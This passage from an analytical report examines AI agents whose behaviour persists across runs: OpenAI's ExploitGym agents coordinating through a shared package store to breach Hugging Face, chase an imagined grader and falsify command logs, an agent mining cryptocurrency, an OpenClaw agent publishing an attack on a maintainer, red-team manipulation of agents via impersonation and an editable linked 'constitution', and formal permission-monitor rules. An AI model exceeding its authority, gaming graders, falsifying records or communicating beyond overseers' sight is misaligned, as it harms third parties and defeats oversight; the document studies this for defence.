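If training did teach ROME to mine, it must have done so indirectly. Perhaps probing the network sometimes helped with a task, and the model developed a general habit of exploring the system as a result. The model may also have had the tendency before reinforcement learning began, since its earlier training presumably included text about people mining on other people's servers.

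The published account doesn't contain enough detail to settle this. It describes the logs but doesn't reproduce them, and it omits the dates, the number of episodes, the rewards those episodes earned and any comparison with the model before reinforcement learning. The team says it analysed the logs statistically, but it reports only the resulting categories. It is also not entirely clear which model was acting. The account first places the events in the collection of example runs, when the team used several scaffolds and different language models, but then attributes them to reinforcement learning. It also doesn't say whether the sandboxes' network restrictions were switched on or where the mined currency would have gone.

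If ROME did learn this in training, the lesson was in its weights, and later versions would have inherited it. The behaviour recurred over several runs, which fits that explanation, but a steady increase would have been better evidence, and the team saw no clear pattern over time. The lasting update that the account documents was meant to discourage such behaviour. The team wrote tasks containing temptations, such as a code-editing job in which changing protected system files looks like a convenient shortcut, and prepared examples of safe behaviour for later training. The account gives no rate of violations before or after this.

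### Isolated agents that found one another

The OpenAI incident is much better documented. In July 2026 the company was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether an agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that its customers' models have. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access, but the agents could install software from a package store that all the sandboxes shared.

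Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reconstructed what happened. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 95% of the agents involved ran an unreleased research model and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol was already on sale, but these copies were being tested.

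On the evening of July 8, an agent concluded that its task was impossible and left a request for help in the package store, where other agents could read it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used this message board to send each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

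OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the programs that process its datasets. They also downloaded four private code repositories and obtained a limited amount of private data.

Impossible tasks seem to have started much of this. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other:

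$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them reason.

### Trying to fool a check that didn't exist

Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the correct flags without doing the tasks. They could have passed by submitting these flags. But some agents had read the public research paper on ExploitGym, which describes a second check on whether the agent used the intended flaw. Although OpenAI's version had no such check, the agents spent days trying to learn how the check worked and how to fool it, and they searched Hugging Face partly for clues. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that none of this improved their scores.

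Wijk and colleagues had a language model classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in task solutions or other agents' records. For about 60, it labeled understanding or reaching the scorer as the main motive, though the investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. This was reward hacking under either description. But Composer had exploited real faults in Cursor's rewards, and these agents were working against a grader they had only read about.

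Many agents recognised that they were exceeding their authority. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Such reasoning rarely stopped them. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it would be social engineering. The agent that had proposed the email complied. Between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none did.

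In Zhang and Zhang's terms, the agents' authority never grew. They had the competence to attack other systems, and the shared package store gave them an affordance OpenAI hadn't intended.

### Lessons in the weights

Agents had been using such boards in training since May. On May 12, according to OpenAI, an agent needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note in the package store asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found notes like this, added their own and began sharing ways to reach the internet.

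After the incident, OpenAI reviewed the written reasoning from a training run that had contributed to the research model. Attempts to probe systems outside the task had become more common as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed fairly flat, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply. Some of the cheating had earned rewards. In one such case, an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original broke into the place where the original was stored and copied the code.

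OpenAI concludes that training reinforced the agents' use of improvised channels and probably made a message board a more obvious idea to them in July. It thinks the habit grew out of legitimate training in which agents cooperate through an official tool.

On July 6, after the agents' activity had brought down the package store, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy, which erased every message. Two days later the agents had built new boards by a different method, so whatever led them to do so was evidently not in the deleted messages. It may have been in the weights, but a capable model trained without such boards might have had the same idea in the same situation. The idea clearly came easily to this model, since two agents set up separate boards within about five hours of each other, the second unaware of the first. Finding out whether training was responsible would require running the same test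 on a model trained without such boards, and OpenAI's technical report doesn't describe such a comparison.

### Lessons in files and messages

The shared store kept more specific knowledge, including working exploits, leaked passwords and notes on what had failed. About ten hours after the main board appeared, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder but a much larger budget. The founder sent the new agent a file of findings and unfinished projects, and the new agent went on to organise work among hundreds of agents. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received assignments traceable to the new agent.

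The board also let the agents learn things that none could have learned alone. An agent normally can't see what happens after it submits its answer, because its run ends. Some agents arranged for information about the grading to reach the board after their runs ended. Others volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts but might help the other agents.

Ways of organising the work also spread. Two agents independently invented personal mailboxes, and others later copied the idea. On July 13, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, agents began signing their messages cryptographically. A later group rediscovered the board and adopted the signing practice.

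The clearest case of inheritance came on July 19, when agents running a different unreleased model in a separate test run found code and key material that earlier agents had left in the package store. According to OpenAI, they used these to regain administrator access. Their model had gone through different post-training, the stage that shapes much of a model's behaviour, and the agents didn't need to rediscover the attack.

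| Lesson | Where it stayed | Whether later agents inherited it |
|---|---|---|
| ROME: probing networks and mining | Weights, if training taught it at all | Unknown |
| OpenAI: a tendency to probe systems and contact other agents | Probably the research model's weights | Probably, since boards returned after the erasure |
| OpenAI: exploits, passwords, tools and plans | Shared files and messages | Yes, including by a different model |
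| OpenAI: mailboxes and signed messages | Messages on the board | Yes, though some agents invented mailboxes independently |

### Collective learning or a shared channel

The incident can be read as collective learning across runs. Each agent ran for a limited time, but its discoveries stayed on the board. OpenAI launched more agents on July 10 and 11, and those that found the board could start with tools and knowledge that other agents had produced. If the whole group counts as one agent, the board was its memory, and over those days the group gained abilities that few members would have developed alone.

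A more modest reading is that many agents were pursuing similar, ordinary goals and had found somewhere to talk. Most of them ran at the same time rather than one after another. No agent's weights changed during the test, and an agent that never found the board would have behaved like any other. Chen and colleagues lean toward this reading and use the incident as an example in which self-evolution is "not itself the failure mechanism".

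Sharing can have a huge effect even if no agent becomes more capable. Suppose that each of $n$ agents has a probability $p$ of finding a way past a barrier by itself. The expected number that get past is:

$$\text{isolated: } np \qquad\qquad \text{sharing: } n\big(1-(1-p)^n\big)$$

In the second case, one agent's success lets all the others through. With 1,200 agents, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the expected number that get through rises from 1.2 to about 839. The one-in-a-thousand chance is invented, and the calculation assumes that every agent reads and uses what the others post. But the example shows why losing the isolation between agents mattered so much. The previous section's formula for expected breaches works only if one success doesn't help the next attempt.

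The modest reading accounts well for most of what happened between July 8 and July 13, but not for the whole history. The training records suggest that the weights had changed before the test, and on July 19 a different model used material from earlier runs. So lessons outlasted the agents that learned them, but there is little sign of recursive improvement in the strict sense. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents never achieved their goal of a general way to fool the scorer in the period studied. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the coordination had helped and how much had been a distraction.

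The model's behaviour also depended heavily on its setup, not just on its weights. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks outside systems during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate of attacks fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and scaffold of a commercial product.

### Limits of the investigation

OpenAI set the period for the outside investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives it as July 7 to 13. The period formally began on June 26, but Wijk and colleagues saw almost nothing from before July 7. Their remit excluded the boards in training, the attack on OpenAI's own systems up to July 19, and how training had produced the behaviour. The evidence about what the weights learned therefore comes from OpenAI alone, as does the account of the second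 model.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They couldn't run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away, and they had to request data rather than retrieve it themselves. OpenAI first selected about 285 transcripts, which covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. At the investigators' request, it later supplied more, for a total of about 1,300. The investigators estimate that these contain a little over 90% of the activity on the main board. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text, and it redacted some details of how the research model had been trained. The investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They didn't accept payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that, in some decisions about the text, they considered the risk of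 discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and they made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. The investigators saw no deliberate deception but couldn't rule it out.

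The records may not be complete or accurate. Agents had found ways to falsify the record of their own commands to fool the check they imagined. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, all of them obvious small tests. But OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both statements could be true if the monitors use a different log, but neither account explains the discrepancy. The investigators also don't know why a large share of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on July 12.

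### Missed warnings and OpenAI's response

OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice the problem. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, staff responding to a security alert found that ExploitGym agents were using the package store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop. After the outage in early July, the security team closed the route that had given agents administrator access and removed the passwords they shared. OpenAI says the leaders of that response didn't know about the board or understand its significance. Testing resumed on July 7.

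Hugging Face discovered the attack on its own. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company disclosed the intrusion on July 16. By then it had told the police, but it did not know who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, an alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's systems, and investigators there connected it to the breach a day later. OpenAI (2026) made its first public statement on July 21.

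The clean-up had to cover every place where the agents had left something. Erasing their messages alone had failed in early July, and locking away one model's weights would not have stopped another model from using the leftover files. OpenAI disabled 311 package repositories that agents had used for messages, deleted 22 administrator accounts they had created and eventually removed the package store from its research sandboxes. It blocked ExploitGym completely. By July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives.

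OpenAI's longer-term changes include tighter network limits, stronger isolation for risky code and monitors that read agents' reasoning during training and testing. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they receive a severe alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. In training, it is extending its use of reward models that discourage unsafe behaviour and teaching agents to be warier of messages from unverified sources. Some of the measures were still only planned in August, including a system to end a test automatically if nobody answers an alert.

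OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its monitoring with this incident in mind, so catching it is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch a different one.

The investigation also left open whether the research model's behaviour could reach OpenAI's products. OpenAI never meant to release that model, but a company can train one model on another's output. Wijk and colleagues name this as a possible route but say it was outside the scope of their work.

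## Cases from agents with lasting memory among people

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its code. The same month, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead six other agents. All seven agents ran on OpenClaw, so they could edit the files that held their identity and memory. They also dealt with people who hadn't set them up, whereas the agents in the OpenAI incident shared their findings only with one another.

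One well-recorded case is enough to prove that something can happen. It can't show how often it happens, because nobody counts the agents that did nothing remarkable, and it seldom shows why it happened without a comparison.

### A rejected contribution

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. According to Longterm Wiki, MJ Rathbun's account on the code-hosting site GitHub was ten days old when it proposed a small change to matplotlib on February 10, reporting a 36% speed-up. The maintainers had reserved the task for newcomers learning to work with the project. Shambaugh closed the proposal, explaining that the account belonged to an AI agent and the task was meant for people.

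The agent replied with a link to a post on its own blog. In the reply, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent accused Shambaugh of gatekeeping and prejudice and told him to judge the code rather than the coder. The post was about 1,100 words long and included invented facts. The agent later published an apology but left the original post online.

Shambaugh's post on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – Forensics and More Fallout*, reconstructs the agent's activity from public GitHub data. The agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours in. Software was therefore probably doing the work, though a person could have sent it instructions at any point.

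The operator then came forward anonymously. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – The Operator Came Forward* quotes the operator's account of a "social experiment" in which the agent would find and fix bugs in scientific software. The operator had told it to schedule its own work and blog about it, and otherwise sent replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it in advance. After the complaints, the operator told the agent to act more professionally, but kept it running for six days after the attack.

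### Who wrote the identity file

MJ Rathbun's personality file, SOUL.md, ended with "This file is yours to evolve. As you learn who you are, update it." OpenClaw's default file also includes an instruction to update it. The combative character Shambaugh met could therefore have developed through many small edits, each building on the last, without anyone choosing it.

Some evidence supports this kind of drift. Many lines in the file read like a language model's prose, and the operator supervised the agent very little. The agent had spent time early on at Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. The operator didn't know when two of the most relevant lines, "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", were added or changed.

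Other evidence suggests that a person wrote at least part of the file. It begins by telling the agent "Your a scientific programming God!", and the line about free speech, one of the two that the operator couldn't date, misspells "amendment". Language models rarely make such mistakes, though they may preserve them when revising a text, so somebody seems to have typed the free speech line. The other undated line, "Don't stand down", is the only one in the published copy with curly apostrophes, so somebody might have pasted it in from another program. The file also instructed the agent to tell the user about any change to it, so it could have drifted unnoticed only if the agent ignored that instruction or the operator overlooked the message. The operator had an obvious reason to play down their own part.

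The agent's testimony doesn't help. In a later post, it said of the file, "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me."

Some of the OpenClaw agents that Liu and colleagues left on Moltbook rewrote their identity files considerably. This shows that drift is possible, but not that it happened to the OpenClaw agent in Hugging Face's account, which had added only a short section about things it had learned.

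The attack may also not have required any drift. Shambaugh was struck by how unremarkable the file was. It contained none of the elaborate tricks for getting around a model's safety training, and it even included an instruction not to be "an asshole". A person could have written all of it in a few minutes without expecting an attack on anyone.

### Shambaugh's odds

Shambaugh estimates a 75% probability that the agent acted on its own, 20% that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and 5% that a person was posing as an agent.

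His evidence for autonomy is the speed of the research and writing, the differences between the agent's prose and the operator's, and the absence of further attacks. But nobody could verify the anonymous operator's story, and the operator could have sent messages throughout the 59 hours. The small chance of an impostor is based partly on a Tsinghua University study, which estimated that 54% of the activity on Moltbook came from people pretending to be bots. Willison thought at the time that an OpenClaw agent might well do this by itself, but that an operator could also easily prompt one to do it.

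Shambaugh doesn't divide the 75% between a file that the operator wrote and a file that the agent had edited into its final form. He thinks the truth probably lies somewhere between the two. Suppose someone did divide it, and gave drift a share $q$ of the autonomous cases. The probability that the agent acted on its own with a file shaped mainly by drift would be:

$$P = 0.75q$$

This is above one half only if $q$ is more than two thirds. The mixed evidence about the file doesn't justify that much confidence, so even someone who accepts Shambaugh's odds shouldn't treat the attack as a confirmed result of self-editing.

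### Harm from inside the sandbox

MJ Rathbun ran in a sandboxed virtual machine, a simulated computer separated from the operator's own, and used its own accounts. The operator set it up this way to protect personal data, and nothing suggests the sandbox failed. The agent did harm through a GitHub account and a website it was supposed to use.

In Zhang and Zhang's terms, the agent already had both the affordance and the authority to publish. No limit treated a post about a named person differently from a post about a bug. If the software had required the operator to approve each post, the operator would have had a chance to stop this one. Instead, the operator had told the agent to respond without asking. The written restraints were in the identity file, which the agent could edit.

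Outside supervision was weak too. The operator switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

### Records that could have settled the case

Shambaugh asked for the history of SOUL.md before the operator came forward. He later published the file's text, but not a history showing who wrote each line and when. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator deleted the agent's virtual machine and server. Shambaugh asked GitHub to preserve the agent's account, but the account records only what the agent did in public.

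Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems from the Forensic Analysis of OpenClaw*, compared disk images of a test machine before and after various actions to find out what OpenClaw records. Their results suggest which files would have helped:

| Question | Useful records | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote each line of SOUL.md? | Dated versions of the file, and session transcripts that log the agent's own edits | The transcripts don't log edits a person makes directly to the file |
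| Did the operator request the attack? | The operator's messages in the transcripts | The operator could have intervened outside OpenClaw |
| Did a scheduled job start it? | Job definitions and run logs | The agent may have created the job on vague instructions |
| Which model wrote the post? | Model changes recorded in the transcripts | The choice of model may not explain the post |
| What reasoning came before it? | Reasoning stored in the transcripts | Some providers return only a summary |

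The dated versions would have been especially useful alongside the transcripts. If "Don't stand down" appeared between two versions and the complete transcripts contained no edit by the agent, then the operator or some other program must have added it. Ordinary cleanup would probably have left the transcripts intact, because OpenClaw renames deleted sessions rather than erasing them, but deleting the entire machine removed that protection.

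Even a complete history wouldn't prove that the disputed lines caused the attack. To test that, an investigator would have to restore the agent to its state before Shambaugh's rejection and run it many times, with and without those lines. Gruber and Hilgert warn that the same input can lead to different actions, so one rerun would prove very little. They also warn that OpenClaw doesn't save the exact text the model receives, so the comparison would be approximate.

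### Twenty researchers and six agents

The second case has much better records. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), researchers set up OpenClaw agents on isolated virtual machines, with email accounts and access to the chat service Discord. The agents had unrestricted use of the command line and could change their own operating instructions. Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on Kimi K2.5. Each agent had an owner, but other researchers could also write to it and were encouraged to find ways to break it.

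The researchers released the full Discord logs and a chart of Ash's edits to its files. Bau Lab's project page, *OpenClaw AI Agents*, also links to a dashboard of edits. With comparable records for MJ Rathbun, Shambaugh could have answered many of his questions.

The laboratory's agents took surprisingly little initiative. They usually asked for detailed instructions, even when their owners had told them to act alone. This may be partly because scheduled tasks often failed to run, but the agents still showed no such initiative after the researchers fixed the set-up. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun had told it to schedule almost everything and not to ask, so its independence may have come more from those instructions than from anything it had learned.

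Shapira and colleagues present eleven main case studies and five more in which their attempts to cause trouble didn't go as expected. A failure rate for the agents can't be calculated from these numbers, because the researchers didn't count their attempts or report every unsuccessful one. They also kept trying new approaches when an attack didn't work. Their stated aim was to show that the weaknesses existed, which required only one example of each.

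### A harmless memory with changeable contents

In the clearest case of lasting influence, a researcher who didn't own Ash persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file, but the document was on a public website where the researcher could still edit it.

The researcher then added "holidays", each with its own rules. On "Agents' Security Test Day", Ash was supposed to get other agents to shut down. When the researcher asked Ash what day it was and told it to check the constitution, Ash sent Flux a manipulative email to try to get it to shut down. The researcher also added a list of banned members, and Ash removed people from the server when asked to enforce the list.

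Nobody had to change the memory file again after the first day. An owner who reviewed the new memory would have seen a link to some reasonable rules, and the file's version history would have shown nothing suspicious afterward. An approved skill poses much the same danger if it downloads a program that somebody later replaces. A safer scaffold would store a fixed copy of the rules, or check the linked text again whenever it changed, as Hermes does with project skills.

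Ash also sent the link to another agent and explained the constitution, without any instruction to do so in the document or from the researcher. This gave the attacker a possible route to a second agent. Shapira and colleagues don't report that the second agent obeyed the rules, so the case shows only that Ash passed on an unsafe instruction.

### Skills and warnings passed between agents

Agents also passed on useful knowledge. Doug had learned, with human help, how to download research papers. When a researcher asked Doug to teach Mira, Doug's first instructions failed because Mira's machine had no browser and the website blocked the download. Doug suggested an alternative address, which worked, and explained how to install a browser. Mira had to test each suggestion and report what went wrong, since a procedure that worked on Doug's machine might not work on Mira's.

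The agents shared a warning with less prompting. One researcher asked both agents to move a file, and Doug refused while Mira complied. Their owner later reminded them to check their email, and they posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel. Doug noticed the similar requests and warned Mira that the requests looked like social engineering, an attempt to manipulate someone into giving away access. Mira agreed, promised to refuse such requests from that researcher, and asked their owner for guidance.

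This is good evidence that agents can pass on more than bad habits to one another. It is weaker evidence of a lasting change, because Shapira and colleagues don't describe any later request that tested Mira's promise. They also don't say whether Mira saved the lesson in its memory. If it didn't, the promise may not have carried over to the next session.

Agents can spread false warnings just as easily. After the main two weeks, a researcher pretending to be Ash's owner told it that a fictitious person was dangerous. Within minutes, Ash emailed the accusation to its contacts without checking it. Doug's warning, by contrast, was useful because Doug had received the same request itself.

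### Short requests that left something running

Some changes lasted because an agent had left a program or scheduled job behind. One researcher asked Ash to record the time of its last check in a file and watch for that record going out of date. Ash started two background programs with no condition for stopping and announced that the setup was complete. In an earlier attempt, when the researcher had asked it only to watch for changes, Ash had sensibly stopped after checking for about three minutes.

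In another test, the researcher told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages and always ask a follow-up question. The conversation lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, which isn't much for that length of time. The agents designed a coordination protocol and wrote a skill for it, and Flux created a scheduled job to check for new messages indefinitely. The more serious problem is that someone other than the agents' owners had started the conversation, and that the skill and the job could outlast it.

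Doug and Mira also agreed to remember every conversation with a researcher who didn't own them. Each kept a separate file that grew with every exchange, and neither told their owner about the storage it used. The researcher then overwhelmed the email server by sending more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes. The memory files didn't cause that outage, but they show that a stranger could take up a growing share of the owner's storage just by asking the agents to remember their conversations.

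### Too little memory, and too much

An agent can also be unsafe because it doesn't remember in one conversation what it learned in another. When one researcher changed their Discord name to that of Ash's owner, Ash noticed that the permanent user ID was wrong and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash couldn't see the earlier conversation there, so it accepted the name as genuine. It deleted its memory and identity files at the researcher's request, changed its own name and gave administrative access to the wrong person.

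The owner could have reduced this risk by adding their permanent Discord ID to the standing instructions in Ash's lasting memory. More generally, an agent's suspicion of someone is of limited use if that person can escape it by starting a new conversation.

Deleting a memory can be unreliable too, because removing text from a memory file doesn't remove it from a session that has already loaded it. Ash had published the names of six researchers without permission, and one of them pressed it for bigger and bigger concessions. Ash removed names, email addresses and research descriptions from its files and said the record was gone. But the current session still contained the conversation, so Ash could still recognise the researcher.

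The same researcher got Ash to agree to leave the server and stop answering other people, but Ash agreed to stay as soon as its owner intervened. Ash refused to delete its entire memory file for the researcher, though in the impersonation case it deleted several such files for someone it believed to be its owner.

### Attacks that failed

The agents resisted several direct attacks. One researcher tried to get an agent to publish a fake system announcement with hidden instructions for other agents. The agent decoded the instructions, recognised them as an attempt to steal data and refused to post them. Similar instructions in an image also failed, as did more than 14 variations on false administrator commands. Another agent refused to forge the sender's address on an email, even when the researcher presented it as a harmless technical challenge.

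Jarvis had already disclosed emails that contained a Social Security number and bank details. But when a researcher asked it to alter an email directly in the server's storage, it refused and would use only the normal email interface. Jarvis and the email server shared storage, so its refusal may have been the only thing that prevented the change.

Doug and Mira also rejected a message from someone who claimed an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts. They were right, but their reasoning was poor. They asked the supposedly stolen Discord account to confirm that it was genuine, then treated each other's agreement as further evidence. If the account had been stolen, the thief could have given the same answer.

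These failures show that the agents didn't simply obey everyone. But they could still be fooled, since after several researchers had failed to impersonate an owner, one of them succeeded by opening a new channel.

### A deleted inbox

In a blog entry dated February 23, Willison (2026) reproduced a user's account of another OpenClaw incident. The user described telling the agent to "confirm before acting" and then watching it delete emails in bulk. A screenshot shows the agent running commands to clear the inbox while the user asked what it was doing. The user couldn't stop it from their phone and had to run to the computer.

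The entry doesn't show why the agent disregarded the instruction or whether its lasting memory contributed, so it is weak evidence about learning. It is, however, a clear example of a limit that existed only as an instruction. OpenClaw also has an approval system that can hold risky commands until a person authorises them. If the user had set it to cover these deletions, the agent would have had to wait for approval even if it had lost track of the instruction.

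## Formal rules for the permissions of an agent that changes

Suppose a programmer lets a coding agent edit a project's files, run its tests and push its work to one branch of the shared code. Over the next month the agent writes itself notes and skills, and its maker replaces the underlying model. The programmer gave permission to the earlier agent, so it isn't obvious that the later one should still have it. Zhang and Zhang call this problem *authorization continuity*, and in July they proposed rules for when a permission should remain valid after an agent changes. They prove theorems about a formal model, but they haven't built the system or measured how often real permissions go out of date.

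The simplest policies all have faults. Granting full access for a whole session takes no account of changes in the agent. Requiring the user to confirm each action catches those changes but interrupts the user constantly. A grant tied to an exact fingerprint of the agent's files lapses whenever the agent saves a harmless note. A grant tied to the list of tools stays valid when the agent gets a new model or a bad memory, and even when it moves from testing code to pushing it, because the tools stay the same.

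Permissions could also follow the needs of the task. For example, a task needs more permissions when a remote testing service replaces a local test routine. But these needs depend on the agent's own state and plans, so an attacker who plants a skill can change them, and a system that simply followed need would grant whatever the planted skill required.

### The ceiling and the envelope

The proposed rules rely on a monitor, a program outside the agent that checks each action before it takes effect. An effect has a type and a resource, such as a push to one named branch. A grant fixes three things when the user issues it:

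- The *effect ceiling* $B$ is the set of all effects that can ever be available under the grant.
- The initial *active authority* $P_0$ is the part of $B$ that the agent can use at the start.
- The *transition envelope* $M$ is the set of kinds of change that the grant survives.

As the work goes on, the software around the agent may propose a different active authority. The monitor keeps only the part that lies under the ceiling:

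$$P_t = P_t^{\text{prop}} \cap B$$

The agent can always give up authority. To gain authority, or to swap one permission for another, it needs whatever evidence the grant specifies, such as a passing test. Only a new grant from the user can change $B$.

The envelope works separately. The monitor gives each change a label $\lambda_i$, and the grant stays alive only while every label so far belongs to the envelope:

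$$\mathrm{Alive}(t) \iff \lambda_i \in M \text{ for all } i \le t$$

Zhang and Zhang suggest watching for changes to the agent's model, memory, skills, tools, access and subagents, as well as to the phase of the task, the outside text the agent treats as instructions, and the protections around the agent. A change outside the envelope suspends the whole grant before the next action.

The monitor admits an action $a_t$ only if the grant is alive and all the effects the action requests, $\mathrm{Req}(a_t)$, belong to $P_t$. A grant can add other conditions, such as a limit on the number of actions.

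### An agent that learns to upload its results

Let $e$ stand for editing the project's files, $r$ for running its tests, $p$ for pushing to the branch and $u$ for uploading results to a remote service. The programmer sets $B = \{e, r, p\}$ and $P_0 = \{e, r\}$, and requires the tests to pass before the agent may push. The envelope covers new notes, new skills and the move from testing to pushing, but not a change of model.

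| Event | In the envelope? | Proposed authority | Active authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work begins | No change yet | $\{e, r\}$ | $\{e, r\}$ |
| Tests pass and the agent moves on to pushing | Yes | $\{e, r, p\}$ | $\{e, r, p\}$ |
| The agent learns a skill that runs tests and uploads the results | Yes | $\{e, r, p, u\}$ | $\{e, r, p\}$ |
| The maker replaces the model | No | $\{e, r\}$ | None, because the grant is suspended |

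At the start, the monitor refuses a push even though $p$ belongs to the ceiling. The passing tests make it available.

The new skill requests $\{r, u\}$. The monitor refuses the whole action, including the test run, because $u$ isn't in the active authority. Better evidence can't change this, since the intersection with $B$ always removes $u$. The agent can still run the tests the old way. If the programmer wants the uploads, they can issue a new grant that adds this one service.

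After the change of model, the monitor refuses even a spelling correction. The correction is well below the ceiling, but the programmer never agreed that a different model could use the grant. A programmer who trusts the maker's upgrades could include them in the envelope. A more cautious programmer could leave out new skills, in which case learning even a harmless local skill would suspend the grant.

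*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* proposes recalculating an agent's authority from policy and current evidence after any change relevant to its permissions, instead of letting the agent inherit its earlier authority by default. The agent may keep only the permissions whose evidence still applies. If its authority changes, the system rejects actions approved under the old authority. This avoids suspending all permissions, but somebody has to determine which evidence each change has undermined.

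### The non-amplification theorem

Zhang and Zhang prove that changes to an agent cannot take its effects outside the ceilings the user has issued. The short version of their theorem has four assumptions:

- **Complete mediation.** Protected effects happen only through actions that the monitor has admitted.
- **Sound effect requests.** The request that the monitor checks covers everything the action will really do. If $\mathrm{Eff}(S_t, a_t)$ is the set of effects that action $a_t$ has when the agent is in state $S_t$, then $\mathrm{Eff}(S_t, a_t) \subseteq \mathrm{Req}(a_t)$.
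- **Contained delegation.** An agent can pass on only authority that it has, so a subagent's authority also lies within a ceiling the user issued.
- **Monitor integrity.** The agent cannot alter the monitor or its stored grants.

The proof follows one protected effect, $x$, back to the ceiling:

1. By complete mediation, the monitor admitted some action $a_t$ that produced $x$. So $x \in \mathrm{Eff}(S_t, a_t)$.
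2. Because requests are sound, $x \in \mathrm{Req}(a_t)$.
3. The monitor admits an action only if its request fits the active authority, and the agent can't have tampered with that check. So $x \in P_t$.
4. If the agent itself acted, $P_t = P_t^{\text{prop}} \cap B$, so $x \in B$.
5. If a subagent acted, its authority lies within its parent's, and so on up a finite chain to an agent that holds a grant from the user. So $x$ lies in that grant's ceiling.

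For an agent acting under its own grant, the argument is a single line:

$$\mathrm{Eff}(S_t, a_t) \subseteq \mathrm{Req}(a_t) \subseteq P_t \subseteq B$$

The proof doesn't depend on what the agent has learned, so the bound stays the same however many times the agent changes. The proof is short because it relies on strong assumptions, and the difficult part for an engineer is making them true.

Sound requests are especially easy to lose. Suppose the scaffold loads a new configuration without informing the monitor, and the ordinary test command now sends its output to a remote server. The command still requests $\{r\}$, but its real effects are $\{r, u\}$. The monitor applies its rule correctly, but to out-of-date information about the agent, so it admits the command every time, and a hundred test runs cause a hundred unauthorised uploads.

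A longer version of the theorem therefore requires the monitor never to underestimate what the agent could achieve by chaining permitted actions. Nobody can calculate this limit exactly, because the actions may include running arbitrary programs, so the monitor has to overestimate and will sometimes stop harmless work. Zhang and Zhang also leave a problem unsolved. Two changes, such as adding a software package and editing a setting, can each be harmless and inside the envelope but together open a route to the network.

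Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent behaves well. In the example, the agent could copy a password into a source file and push it. Editing and pushing are both below the ceiling, but everyone who can read the branch could then see the password. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, identifies harm from combinations of authorised actions as a distinctive risk of agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, adds that limits on authority don't help when a poisoned memory leads an agent to use a permitted tool in the wrong situation.

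### Why a good record can't raise the ceiling

The programmer in the example required tests to pass before a push. The agent can edit the project's files, though, which may include the tests, so it can always produce a pass. The rule may prevent accidents, but it doesn't protect against a malicious skill, which could use $\{e, r\}$ to obtain $p$.

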